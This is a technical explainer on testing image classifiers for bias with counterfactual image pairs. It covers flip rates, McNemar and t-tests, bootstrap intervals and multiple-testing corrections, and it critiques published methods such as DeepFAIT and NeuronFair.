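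Xu attributes the difference between synthetic and real faces to SDXL, which varies the lighting and composition along with the skin tone. That seems at most a partial explanation, because each asymmetry is a comparison between versions of a single picture whose composition stays the same. The generated faces may instead have been too bright or glossy, so that darkening them made them look more natural. The 54 synthetic faces also came from only nine starting points (three scenes with three random seeds each), each in six skin tones, so they were less varied than 54 unrelated faces would be.

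These programs produce scores and have no labels or threshold, so there are no flips to count. Their tendency to give altered photographs lower scores may not carry over to a smile detector, which is not meant to rate picture quality. A tester can still use the same design with a classifier by applying the same shift to the skin and to the background and counting the flips from each. Synthetic results still need to be repeated on real photographs.

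### What to do with faulty pairs

The tester can edit a faulty pair again, discard it, or keep it and adjust the result. Editing again is worth trying first, but it may not fix many pairs. Ding and colleagues allowed one more attempt, which fixed about 20% of the failed edits, and excluded the rest. Every group should get the same number of attempts. That number should be small, because an editor with enough attempts will eventually produce a faulty image that passes the checks.

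Discarding is simple, but it changes the sample. For CelebA-CF, reviewers rejected 57% of the pairs that started from a woman and 80% of those that started from a man. The 720 original photographs were balanced by sex, so about 155 of the remaining pairs started from a woman and 72 from a man. (The published rejection rates for LFW-CF, 70% and 69%, must contain a mistake, because keeping 144 of 632 pairs means rejecting 77%.)

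Suppose a classifier flips on 3% of the pairs that start from a woman and 9% of those that start from a man. The overall flip rate would be 4.9% in this sample, but 6% if the sample had equal numbers of each. The tester can correct for this by calculating the two rates separately and averaging them.

Weighting does not help if the kept pairs are unusual within their own group. For example, the men whose photographs were kept may have had softer features and no beards, which would make them easier to edit. One way to check for this is to run the classifier on the original photographs from both the kept and the discarded pairs. If the discarded photographs scored closer to the threshold on average, the classifier's decisions on those pairs would probably have flipped more often, so the measured flip rate is likely too low.

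Adjusting is possible if the tester can measure the fault. In another experiment, Xu stretched or squeezed the torsos in 54 synthetic pictures to see whether the scorers preferred a particular body width. Stretching also distorts the picture, so Xu fitted the equation

score = α + β × width + γ × distortion,

in which β is the effect of width once distortion is taken into account. More distortion lowered all four scores, and only PickScore still showed a significant effect of width. But the measure of width had barely responded to the stretching, so even that result is unreliable. Xu concluded that this method cannot measure bias about body width. For skin tone, the ITA followed the lightness shifts closely.

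When nobody can measure the fault in every pair, people can still audit a random sample. In Alavi's method, reviewers estimate the share of accepted pairs that are faulty, and the tester divides the measured flip rate by one minus the highest plausible value of that share. If 20 of 200 audited pairs are faulty, the true share could be as high as about 14%. With a measured rate of 7.6%, the rate for sound pairs is then at most about 7.6/0.86, or 8.8%. This protects against underestimating discrimination, but it doesn't show how much of the 7.6% comes from faulty pairs.

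Reviewers can estimate the flip rate among sound pairs by checking every pair that flipped and a random sample of those that did not. In the example at the start of this section, they would inspect all 76 flips and find that 36 came from sound pairs. Of 200 pairs sampled from the 924 that did not flip, about 187 would be sound, which suggests roughly 864 sound pairs among the 924. The corrected flip rate is 36/(36 + 864), or 4%, and the reviewers check 276 pairs instead of 1,000. They should see the pairs in random order, without knowing which ones flipped. Otherwise they may look harder for faults in the pairs that count against the classifier.

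## Scoring the classifier on the pairs

After removing the faulty pairs, the tester runs the classifier on both images in each remaining pair and compares the outputs. Suppose a tester runs a smile detector on 1,000 photographs of faces and on a copy of each with darker skin. The table gives invented results.

| | Darker copy: smiling | Darker copy: not smiling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: smiling | 500 | 60 | 560 |
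| Original: not smiling | 20 | 420 | 440 |
| Total | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |

### Flip rate and net change

The classifier labels only the lighter-skinned image "smiling" in 60 of the 1,000 pairs and only the darker-skinned image in 20. The label differs in 80 pairs, so the flip rate is 8%. Jung and colleagues call this rate counterfactual disparity and note that other researchers call it the switch rate.

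The net change is the number of gains minus the number of losses, divided by the number of pairs. Here it is (20 − 60)/1,000, or −4 percentage points, which equals the change in the share of faces labelled "smiling", from 56% to 52%. Dash and colleagues used the same quantity, on a scale from −1 to 1, as their bias score for CelebA photographs, so that score would be −0.04 here.

A small net change can hide many flips. If 240 faces lost the label and 200 gained it, the net change would still be −4 points, but the flip rate would be 44%. Denton and colleagues describe their net measure as the likelihood of a flip, which is accurate only if every flip is in the same direction. They also counted the two directions separately, which is the safest way to report the result.

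*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) divides each count by the number of cases that could have flipped in that direction. The detector removed the label from 60 of the 560 faces that had it (10.7%) and added it to 20 of the 440 that did not (4.5%). These rates are easier to compare between test sets than the counts. In a set where 950 of the 1,000 originals had the label, at most 50 could gain it, so the number of gains would be low for any detector.

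### Score differences

The mean score difference is the average of f(x′) − f(x) over the pairs, where f(x) is the detector's score for the original and f(x′) is its score for the darker copy. Suppose it is −0.03 in the example. This measure includes score changes that don't change the label, but increases and decreases cancel out, as they do in the net change.

Averaging the absolute difference |f(x′) − f(x)| prevents the cancelling. Denton and colleagues mentioned this option but preferred the signed version because they were looking for systematic bias. However, any disturbance to the image raises the absolute average. If it were 0.10 for darker skin and 0.06 for a control edit, much of the 0.10 could be due to the editing.

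Scores also help explain why the same detector can have different flip rates on different sets of photographs. If darkening lowered every score by 0.03, only faces that scored between 0.50 and 0.53 would flip. A test set of broad grins and blank stares would contain few such faces, and the detector would look almost perfectly fair. The tester should therefore report how many originals scored near the threshold.

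### Several values of the attribute

Skin tone can take more than two values, so the tester may want more than one altered copy. Suppose the tester adds three intermediate skin tones for one of the 60 faces that lost the label. From lightest to darkest, the scores are 0.62, 0.58, 0.54, 0.49 and 0.42.

The average is 0.53 and the variance, the average squared distance from that average, is about 0.0049. The square root of the variance, the standard deviation, is 0.07, which is easier to read because it is in the same units as the scores. The variance does not show which skin tone scored lowest, because reversing the order of the five scores would leave it the same. It also does not show whether any label changed.

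With a threshold of 0.5, two of the five versions get a different label from the original. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues, 2026) averages over all the versions, so this face would contribute 2/5 to its flip rate. Themis, the tool for tabular data, would count the face as a full case of discrimination because at least one version flips. Such a count tends to rise as the tester adds versions, so it is comparable only between tests with the same number of versions.

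The worst case is the version with the worst result. If the person is smiling, it is the darkest one, at 0.42. This measure is useful when a single bad outcome matters, but one botched edit can determine it. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore also average the results of the worst few versions and call this average the tail risk.

They compute these measures from the loss, a penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. A common version is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct label. For the smiling face, the loss rises from 0.48 for the original to 0.87 for the darkest version. It averages 0.64 over the five versions and 0.79 over the worst two. Unlike flips and variance, the loss requires the true label.

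### McNemar's test

If darkening the skin had no systematic effect on the detector, a flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one. If b pairs lose the label and c pairs gain it, the statistic is

(b − c)²/(b + c) = (60 − 20)²/80 = 20.

If there were no systematic effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84, the usual threshold for statistical significance, about 5% of the time. It would reach 20 about eight times in a million. The 920 pairs that did not flip do not affect the statistic.

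*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) states the null hypothesis as equality between the two overall rates, which here are 56% and 52%. The test therefore assesses the net change, not the flip rate. The table compares the smile detector with three other imaginary detectors, each tested on 1,000 pairs.

| Lose "smiling" | Gain "smiling" | Flip rate | Net change (points) | McNemar's statistic |
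|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 8% | −4 | 20 |
| 40 | 0 | 4% | −4 | 40 |
| 240 | 200 | 44% | −4 | 3.6 |
| 300 | 300 | 60% | 0 | 0 |

The last detector changes its answer for most people, but its McNemar statistic is zero, so it would look like the fairest of the four if McNemar's test were the only result reported.

The formula is an approximation that is less reliable when there are few flips. Fagerland and colleagues give the example of 21 children examined for over-reactive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven developed the condition and one lost it. The formula gives a p-value of 0.034, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance.

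The exact version of the test uses the probabilities of fair coin tosses instead. With eight tosses, the probability of at most one head is 9/256, and doubling this to cover both directions gives a p-value of 0.070. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split, 8/256, which gives 0.039.

Fagerland and colleagues calculated the false-alarm rates of these versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, using a limit of 5%. The exact test's rate averaged only 2%, and being this strict makes it miss real differences. The plain formula exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never exceeded 5.4%. The mid-p version never exceeded the limit, and a spreadsheet can calculate it, so it is a good default. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for assessing medical AI, also describes it as often preferred for small and moderate samples.

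### Allowing for editing noise

Suppose the tester also applies a control edit to the same 1,000 photographs. After the edit, the classifier removes the label from 15 faces and adds it to 15 others. The net change is zero, but the control flip rate is 3%, so part of the 8% is probably editing noise.

The difference between the two rates is 5 percentage points. This is a reasonable estimate of the effect of skin tone if both edits disturb the detector equally, but we cannot tell from it which of the 80 flips were noise.

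The tester can also use McNemar's test to check whether the 8% flip rate under the skin edit is really higher than the 3% under the control. This requires recording whether each photograph flipped under each edit. Suppose 20 photographs flipped under both, 60 only under the skin edit and 10 only under the control. The statistic is (60 − 10)²/70, or 35.7. Even if the flip rates were the same but no photograph had flipped under both, it would be (80 − 30)²/110, or 22.7, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

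The control also supports the net change, because the control edit added the label as often as it removed it. If it had removed the label from 45 faces and added it to 5, its own net change would have been −4 points. The tester would then have had no good evidence that darker skin, rather than the editing, made the detector report fewer smiles.

The tester can conclude from the actual results that darkening the skin in these photographs makes the detector less likely to report a smile, and that the kind of editing noise the control measured does not explain this. They cannot yet conclude that the detector makes more mistakes on darker skin, because that depends on the true labels. If 50 of the 60 people who lost the smile label were smiling, darkening the skin caused 50 new mistakes and corrected 10.

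A change can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. In 100,000 pairs, 4,100 losses and 3,900 gains would give a statistic of 5, which is significant, but the net change would be only −0.2 percentage points. The tester should compare the net change with the limit they set before the test.

### Paired t-tests and intervals

The paired t-test does for scores roughly what McNemar's test does for labels. The tester subtracts the original's score from the copy's in every pair and calculates

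t = d̄/(s/√n),

where d̄ is the mean difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of pairs. With a large sample, a value beyond about ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. If d̄ is −0.03 and s is 0.12, then t is −7.9 for 1,000 pairs.

Pairing makes a large difference to t here because subtracting within pairs removes most of the variation between people. Some people smile much more broadly than others, so the scores within each set of images might have a standard deviation of 0.3. A tester who treated the originals and the copies as two unrelated groups would get a t of only −2.2.

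The t-test measures only the average change, so opposite changes cancel. For continuous scores, Ma and colleagues, who defined counterfactual invariance for medical images, recommend the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions. It can detect a change in the spread of the scores, but it does not track which face got which score. If half of the faces went from 0.4 to 0.6 and the other half from 0.6 to 0.4, every label would flip but the two distributions would be identical. A histogram of the differences within pairs would show these changes.

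An interval is more informative than a test because it shows how large the effect might be. To get a bootstrap interval, the tester draws 1,000 pairs at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculates the measure. They do this at least 1,000 times and take the range of the middle 95% of the results. The two images in a pair must stay together in each draw. For the smile detector, the interval would be roughly 6.3% to 9.7% for the flip rate and −5.7 to −2.3 points for the net change.

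The bootstrap works for almost any average, including the variance across skin tones, but it fails when no pair flips. If 200 pairs produce no flips, every bootstrap draw also has no flips, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. For the same pairs, the Wilson interval, a formula that Balakrishnan and colleagues used for error rates, runs from 0% to 1.9%.

None of these intervals accounts for uncertainty about the causal graph. For tabular data, Valério and colleagues address this by resampling the data 100 times, searching for causal graphs that fit each sample, and calculating the two directional flip rates under every graph. The range of results shows how much the conclusion depends on the graph.

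In their synthetic experiment, the search found 327 graphs without prior knowledge and 109 with the constraint that no other variable could cause the protected attribute. For one simple classifier, adding this constraint cut the average variance of a person's counterfactual scores from 0.0126 to 0.0006. A tester working with X-rays would probably be choosing between only two or three graphs, but can report the range in the same way.

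### How many pairs to use

The power of McNemar's test, its chance of detecting a real effect, depends on the number of flips. If three-quarters of flips go one way, as in the example, the tester needs about 29 flips for an 80% chance of a significant result. At a flip rate of 8%, that takes about 360 pairs. If the split were 45 to 35, the tester would need about 500 flips, or 6,250 pairs.

Existing test sets are often smaller than this. Jung and colleagues report a flip rate of 10.3% for an ordinary classifier on the 230 pairs of CelebA-CF. That is about 24 flips, and the Wilson interval runs from about 7% to 15%. A difference of two or three points between classifiers on such a set could easily be chance.

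Training adds another source of variation because it starts from random numbers. When Jung and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier four times, the flip rate on CelebA-CF had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and 4.2 points for one fairness method. Comparing training methods therefore requires several runs of each, though a tester judging one finished product can ignore this variation.

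### Several pairs from one photograph

A tester can make 1,000 pairs by editing each of 200 photographs five times, but these pairs carry less information than 1,000 pairs made from different photographs. If the classifier's score for a photograph is close to the decision threshold, all five edits may change the decision.

A common correction divides the number of pairs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs per photograph and ρ is the correlation between their results. With five pairs per photograph and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3, so the 1,000 pairs count as about 333 independent pairs. McNemar's statistic in the example would fall from 20 to about 6.7. If the five results for each photograph were always the same, it would fall to 4, which is barely significant.

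The simplest remedy is for the bootstrap to draw photographs instead of pairs, and to take all the pairs from each photograph drawn. The tester can also average the results for each photograph and run a t-test on the 200 averages. Either method could also be used for REFLECT's hiring test, where all 24,000 cases came from 48 source photographs. If there are several photographs of one person, the results can be grouped by person in the same way.

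### Testing many labels or attributes

Testing a service's 40 labels at the 5% level produces about two false alarms on average, even if none of the labels is biased. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 40 tests, each p-value must be below 0.05/40, or 0.00125, which requires a McNemar statistic of about 10.4. The smile detector's statistic of 20 would still be significant, but a statistic of 6 would not.

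Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. The tester compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. A tester who wants a list of suspicious labels to investigate can use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which allows some false alarms on the list but limits their expected share. For all three methods, the number of tests includes those with no significant result.

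### Adjusting for measured unintended changes

Suppose raters notice that darkening the skin also made some of the mouths look less like smiles. If they score this change for every pair, the tester can fit the equation

d = β₀ + β₁u + ε,

where d is the difference in the detector's scores, u is the change in the rated smile and ε is whatever the equation does not explain. β₀ estimates the score difference for a pair in which the smile stayed the same. If the average u is −0.2 and β₁ is 0.05, the altered mouths account for −0.01 of the mean difference of −0.03, leaving −0.02 for skin tone.

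Balakrishnan and colleagues used a similar equation for their gender classifiers, but applied it to single images. It predicts whether the classifier makes a mistake from all the rated features together:

e = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε.

Here e is the error, and each x is 1 if the image has a particular feature, such as dark skin or long hair, and 0 otherwise. Each coefficient estimates how much its feature changes the error when the other features stay fixed.

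Because an error is either present or absent, they fitted a logistic regression, whose coefficients are changes in the log-odds of an error. A coefficient of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, which would raise an error rate from 5% to 9.6%, or from 50% to 67%.

They list three conditions for reading a coefficient as a causal effect. The equation must have roughly the right shape, include every relevant feature, and leave out features that the attribute influences. Nobody had rated the earrings, so the equation left out a relevant feature. Its shape was also imperfect, because the effects of some features depended on other features. Age affected the errors differently for boys and girls than for men and women, which is one reason they removed children and teenagers.

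Testers can easily overlook the condition about influenced features. If a tester counts beards as part of sex, adding beards to the equation removes some of the effect they want to measure. The equation from Balakrishnan and colleagues includes facial hair and makeup alongside gender, so its gender coefficient excludes any effect gender has through facial hair or makeup.

Adjustment also depends on accurate ratings. If raters notice only half of the altered smiles, the regression will usually correct too little. Discarding or re-editing the worst pairs is therefore better than relying on regression to correct for them.

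### Testing the test on classifiers of known bias

A statistical test that is correct in theory can still give wrong results when an imperfect generator produces the images. Ma and colleagues examined this by running their test on many classifiers whose bias they had measured separately.

Their generator makes a version of each X-ray for each racial group. According to their proof, the test measures the average squared distance between the classifier's output for one version and its average output over all versions. This is a form of the variance across attribute values, so increases and decreases in the output do not cancel out. The formula printed for the test does not match the proof. Its two sides can be equal only if the classifier never reports the disease, so the proof is a better starting point for reimplementing the test.

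The first experiment used 1,000 classifiers trained on synthetic data. Each example was a list of 32 numbers instead of an image, generated by known equations, so the true counterfactuals were available. A classifier counted as biased if changing the protected attribute left its expected prediction the same in fewer than 80% of cases. With a limit of 5%, the test flagged 96.1% of the biased classifiers and 22.0% of the fair ones.

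The 22.0% is not quite a false-alarm rate, because a classifier counted as "fair" could still change its prediction in up to a fifth of cases, so some of the flags were justified. But the test is still a problem for a tester who wants to separate serious bias from slight bias. If 20 of 100 classifiers were biased, the test would flag about 19 of them and about 18 of the other 80. Nearly half of the flags would then be for classifiers that were fair or nearly so.

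The second experiment used real chest X-rays from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, with 100 classifiers for each collection. The classifiers predicted five conditions, and the protected attribute was self-reported race. The table gives the share of classifiers that the test flagged.

| Data | Biased classifiers flagged (%) | Least biased classifiers flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 96.1 | 22.0 |
| CheXpert | 96.3 | 15.3 |
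| MIMIC-CXR | 95.7 | 14.7 |

The X-ray results are weaker evidence than the synthetic ones, although the numbers look better. No true counterfactual X-rays exist, so Ma and colleagues estimated each classifier's bias using their own generator. If the generator changed something besides race, the test results and the bias estimates used to check them could both be wrong in the same way.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the test can reject a fair classifier or accept an unfair one if traces of race remain in the latent code, or if the generator adds marks that look like disease. They also warn that testing race and sex separately can miss a bias that affects only one combination of the two, such as Black women.

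### Sixteen versions of each X-ray

Ibrahim and colleagues added known amounts of bias to classifiers that detect effusions. They made 16 versions of each X-ray, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90. They then checked whether their measures rose as the bias increased.

They added the bias in three ways. First, they raised the log-odds of disease for every woman by 0.5, 1 or 2. Second, they removed most of the diseased men and healthy women from the training data, so that the classifier learned to associate effusion with women. Third, they trained classifiers to associate effusion with old age in a similar way. The table gives the results of raising the log-odds for women on CheXpert.

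| Amount added for women | Ordinary loss | Average loss over 16 versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.444 | 0.594 |
| 0.5 | 0.445 | 0.724 |
| 1 | 0.443 | 0.771 |
| 2 | 0.502 | 0.919 |

The ordinary loss, calculated on the unedited X-rays, hardly changed until the bias was large, while the average loss over the 16 versions rose at every step. Over repeated runs, the ordinary loss rose in an average of 6.3 of the nine steps (three for each kind of bias), compared with 7.3 to 8.7 for the various counterfactual losses. The advantage was smaller on MIMIC-CXR, where the ordinary loss rose in 7.0 steps and the counterfactual losses rose in 7.0 to 8.3.

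The ordinary loss is a weak baseline, since nobody would normally look for sex bias in a figure that pools men and women. The worst-case results also appear to contain a misprint. For one classifier, the published worst case is 1.390, but the average of its worst tenth is 1.991, and the worst case cannot be lower than that average.

The flip rate and the variance of the scores correlated strongly with the gap between groups in AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks diseased patients above healthy ones. Neither measure needs true labels, so a hospital could use pairs to look for bias before doctors have confirmed the diagnoses.

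The flip rate also detected a bias that the AUC gap cannot. Adding the same amount to every woman's log-odds does not change the ranking among women, so their AUC stays the same. But when Ibrahim and colleagues trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR, the flip rate rose from 14.3% with no added bias to 18.8% and 24.3% with the two larger amounts. Comparing false-alarm rates between men and women would probably have revealed the same problem, but that comparison requires true labels.

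The starting flip rate of 14.3% is a concern. The classifier may already have been biased, the generator may have disturbed the images, or a change of age from 20 to 90 may rightly affect the diagnosis. The study had no control edit to separate these explanations. Training on the most skewed data raised the flip rate only to 15.8% for sex and 17.4% for age, so a hospital with a single classifier could not tell from a rate of 16% whether that classifier was biased.

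Similarly, the variance for the classifier with no added bias is 0.0198 in one table and 0.0358 in another that describes the same experiment. The higher figure is probably a copying error, since it is identical to the value for a different classifier. If it were correct, most of the added biases would have lowered the variance.

### Rare groups

Ibrahim and colleagues also prove that counterfactual images can give more precise estimates for rare groups. Suppose only 40 of 1,000 photographs show people with darker skin, and a tester wants the detector's average score for that group. If the scores have a standard deviation of σ = 0.3, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is 0.3/√40, or about 0.047.

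The alternative is to make a darker-skinned version of all 1,000 photographs and average the detector's scores for those. The variance of this estimate is at most

(σ² + σ_g²)/1,000,

where σ_g is the standard deviation of the noise that the generator adds to the scores. If σ_g is 0.1, the standard error is 0.01, almost five times smaller. The rarer the group, the greater the advantage.

The proof assumes that the generator and its causal model are correct. If the generator gives every darker face a slightly flatter smile, the estimate will be precise but wrong, and adding photographs will not correct it. The two averages can also differ for a legitimate reason. If the 40 real photographs are mostly dimly lit, their average includes the effect of the lighting, while the edited photographs keep the lighting of the originals. The tester should report both averages, with the wider interval for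 the real photographs.

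## Searching for pairs that the classifier treats differently

A tester can search for as many pairs as possible on which the classifier changes its answer, including some that ordinary sampling would rarely find. Developers can study these pairs or retrain the classifier on them. But as with the directed search in Aequitas, the number of pairs found depends on the search method and on how long the tester runs it, so it can't be used as a flip rate, which estimates how often the classifier changes its answer.

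*NeuronFair* (2021) introduced a search method of the same name and compared it with two others, ADF and its faster successor, EIDIG. All three searched for failures in a face detector, a program that decides whether a picture contains a face. The table gives the results for pairs meant to differ in gender.

| Search method | Discriminatory pairs found | Share of generated cases that flipped (%) |
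|---|---|---|
| ADF | 1,087 | 11.58 |
| EIDIG | 2,895 | 12.50 |
| NeuronFair | 10,578 | 69.90 |

The count rose almost tenfold even though the detector was the same each time. Neither column shows how often the detector would treat men and women differently in ordinary photographs.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Imitator*, report the number of flips a search finds separately from the model's flip rate. In an hour of searching a model trained on census data, Aequitas found 3,393 rows whose prediction flipped when race was changed, and their own method found 132,018. The model's prediction flipped for 7.13% of randomly generated rows and 16.31% of the rows in the original data.

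### DeepFAIT

DeepFAIT, by Zhang and colleagues, seems to have been the first fairness-testing framework built for image classifiers. It makes image pairs with a CycleGAN, adds noise to them to search for more pairs that the classifier treats differently, and uses the activity inside the network to judge how thorough the test was.

Zhang and colleagues tested two classifiers. One recognises the 2,622 celebrities in the VGGFace collection with 97.28% accuracy. The other sorts faces from FairFace into nine age groups with 96.08% accuracy, which is surprisingly high for that task. The researchers used one CycleGAN, trained on CelebA, to change the apparent gender of the faces, and another, trained on a collection built for research into racial bias, to change the apparent race.

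The researchers report no human check of the edited faces. They checked by hand the race and gender that a fan website listed for each celebrity, but this confirms only the labels of the original photographs. They acknowledge that a CycleGAN may alter the lighting or a person's identifying features.

That second fault matters a great deal for VGGFace, which recognises celebrities. If an edit turns an actress into a man who no longer looks like her, the classifier has arguably made no mistake when it stops identifying her. The age classifier is better suited to this test, provided that the edit doesn't change the person's apparent age.

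### The same noise on both images

The search starts from a pair that does not flip and adds the same perturbation, a set of small changes to the pixels, to both images. If x is the original, x′ the altered image and p the perturbation, the aim is to make M(x + p) and M(x′ + p) as different as possible. DeepFAIT chooses p in one of three ways:

- Random generation raises each pixel value by 5, lowers it by 5 or leaves it alone.
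- Gaussian noise draws each change from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 7. It resembles the speckle in a photograph taken in poor light.
- Gradient-based generation applies ADF's rule to pixels. Where the gradients of the loss for the two images have the same sign, it moves the pixel value 5 units in that direction.

The table works through the gradient rule for four invented pixels.

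| Pixel | Values in x and x′ | Gradient signs | Change | New values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120, 90 | +, + | +5 | 125, 95 |
| 2 | 80, 60 | −, − | −5 | 75, 55 |
| 3 | 200, 170 | +, − | 0 | 200, 170 |
| 4 | 60, 50 | −, + | 0 | 60, 50 |

Moving an image along the gradient raises the loss, which makes the classifier less confident in its current label. The rule does this to both images at once, so it doesn't directly widen the gap between their scores. It pushes both scores towards the threshold, and the classifier labels the images differently if one crosses before the other. Suppose a smile detector with a threshold of 0.5 scores two images at 0.80 and 0.77. If the noise lowers both scores by 0.28, they become 0.52 and 0.49, and the pair counts as discriminatory although the gap is still 0.03.

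The search can run for up to ten rounds. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, ten steps of 5 could move a pixel value by 50, which would be plainly visible. A tester should therefore look at the noisy images as well as the original pairs.

### "Fairness-related" neurons

DeepFAIT tries to find the neurons that matter for fairness. A neuron is a small unit of a network, and its activation is the number it passes to the next layer. For each neuron, DeepFAIT records how much the activation differs between the two images in every pair, then compares the pairs that flipped with those that did not.

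The comparison uses the Kruskal–Wallis test, which works on ranks. The tester ranks all N differences from smallest to largest and adds up the ranks in each group, giving R₀ for the n₀ pairs that kept their label and R₁ for the n₁ pairs that flipped. The statistic is

H = 12/(N(N + 1)) × (R₀²/n₀ + R₁²/n₁) − 3(N + 1).

Suppose the differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in three pairs that kept their label, and 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 in three that flipped. The rank sums are 6 and 15, so H = 12/42 × (12 + 75) − 21, or about 3.86. This just exceeds the 5% threshold of 3.84, so the neuron counts as fairness-related. (Six pairs are too few for the threshold to be accurate, but the arithmetic is the same for any number.)

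In the five VGGFace layers that Zhang and colleagues list, 65% to 100% of neurons passed this test. In the FairFace classifier, 83% to almost 100% did. Because most neurons pass, the test does little to show where a bias comes from.

The high shares are unsurprising. If the classifier gives two images different labels, their activations must differ somewhere, and larger edits tend to produce both larger activation differences and more flips. A large sample also makes tiny effects significant. With 100,000 pairs, half of them flipped, a neuron would pass if the flipped pairs ranked on average at about the 50.2nd percentile and the others at the 49.8th. Even if no neuron had a connection to fairness, about 205 of the 4,096 in a layer would pass by chance. The researchers describe no correction for multiple tests.

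The size of H is more informative than whether it passes the threshold. A few neurons had very high values, up to 9,309 for race and 646 for gender in VGGFace's last hidden layer. Zhang and colleagues therefore use only the ten highest-ranked neurons in each layer for some of their measures.

### Five measures of difference

DeepFAIT compares the activity that the two images produce inside the network. Suppose a layer has four neurons, with activations of 4, 2, 0 and 1 for the first image and 3, 0, 1 and 2 for the second. Three of the measures describe the whole layer:

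- The Tanimoto coefficient divides the number of neurons active for both images by the number active for either. Here it is 2/4, or 0.5.
- Cosine similarity treats each set of activations as an arrow and measures how closely the two arrows point the same way. Here it is 14/√(21 × 14), or about 0.82.
- Spearman correlation compares the order of the neurons from least to most active. Here it is 0.4, where 1 would mean the same order.

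The other two measures apply to a single neuron that is active for both images. The absolute distance is the difference between its two activations, and the relative distance is the larger activation divided by the smaller. For the first neuron, these distances are 1 and about 1.33.

DeepFAIT calculates coverage by dividing a measure's range into 1,000 equal bins and finding the share of bins that contain at least one pair. With ten bins from 0 to 1, for example, four pairs with cosine similarities of 0.82, 0.85, 0.91 and 0.97 would occupy two bins and give a coverage of 20%. The idea comes from software testing, where coverage usually means the share of a program's code that the tests have run. High coverage shows that the pairs varied in how they affected the network, but not that any of them were valid.

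For race on FairFace, cosine coverage was 32.5% with 10,000 pairs that had not flipped. Adding 10,000 flipped pairs from the gradient search raised it to 82.0%. Adding any pairs would probably have raised coverage, because new pairs can fill empty bins without emptying others, and there is no comparison with adding another 10,000 pairs that did not flip. Still, adding 10,000 flipped pairs made with Gaussian noise raised coverage to only 40.9%, so the kind of pair matters as well as the number.

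### Coverage and fairness across 40 altered networks

Zhang and colleagues made 40 damaged copies of the celebrity recogniser, ten with each of four kinds of damage, such as adding random noise to the network's weights or shuffling them. The copies' accuracy ranged from 94.00% to 97.28%. Their fairness scores, the share of the original test pairs whose classification stayed the same when gender changed, varied more, from 64.37% to 89.10%.

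For each copy, the researchers drew 10,000 pairs that had not flipped and calculated coverage in the last hidden layer. Coverage by each of the three layer measures had a correlation of at least 0.85 with the fairness score. The correlations for the two single-neuron distances were negative, at −0.69 and −0.90.

These correlations are strong, but they're weaker evidence than they look because the fairness score and the coverage both come from the same CycleGAN's pairs. If the CycleGAN changed people's identities along with their gender, a copy that reacted strongly to the identity change would score badly for fairness, and its coverage could change for the same reason. The 40 copies also came from a single network. Shuffling a network's weights probably makes it less stable in general, so the correlations may partly reflect how much the shuffling damaged each copy.

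Zhang and colleagues explain the positive correlations by saying that a fairer model tolerates greater differences in its internal activity, and the negative ones by saying that the neurons' outputs differ little in a fair model. Each explanation may hold for the measures it covers, but together they would have fitted almost any result.

Coverage is also a poor substitute for the flip rate in practice. To calculate coverage on pairs that did not flip, the tester must first run the classifier on all the pairs, which already gives the flip rate. Coverage can still help a tester choose a varied set of pairs.

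### Retraining on selected pairs

DeepFAIT uses the layer measures to choose pairs for retraining. It divides the range of a measure into equal sections and takes the same number of pairs from each. If the cosine similarities run from 0.5 to 1 and the tester wants 1,000 pairs from five sections, the method takes 200 pairs between 0.5 and 0.6, 200 between 0.6 and 0.7, and so on. Random selection would take most pairs from the sections that contain the most.

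Zhang and colleagues tried this on the FairFace classifier, choosing 10% of the gradient-generated pairs for retraining. They compared each measure with random choice over five repeats. Choosing by cosine similarity did best, improving fairness by 5.15 percentage points more than random choice for race and 4.08 points more for gender. Spearman correlation also beat random choice, but the Tanimoto coefficient did worse, by 1.16 and 1.73 points. Accuracy fell by at most 1.44%.

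The gains suggest that using more varied pairs helps, since the same number of pairs repaired more failures. But the validation set contained only pairs that had flipped before retraining, taken from the original test data and the three noise methods, so it could not show whether retraining caused new flips among pairs that the classifier had previously treated alike.

### Fragility and discrimination

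A classifier is fragile on an image if its answer changes after a small edit that should not matter, such as added noise, a slight blur or cropping by a few pixels. Discrimination is narrower, because the change in the answer has to come from the protected attribute. A search that adds noise until the answer changes can easily find fragility and report it as discrimination. Zhang and colleagues observe that generating unfair cases pushes images towards the decision boundary, which also makes the classifier less robust on them.

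The image experiments in *NeuronFair* are the clearest case of pairs that may not differ in the protected attribute. To make a pair, the method uses the gradient of a gender classifier to add noise to a photograph until the predicted gender changes. The face need not look any more like a woman's or a man's. The gender classifier also shares its image-processing layers with the face detector under test, so noise that changes the predicted gender is likely to affect the detector's output too. The 10,578 pairs found this way are therefore evidence that the detector is sensitive to carefully chosen noise, but they provide little evidence that it treats men and women differently.

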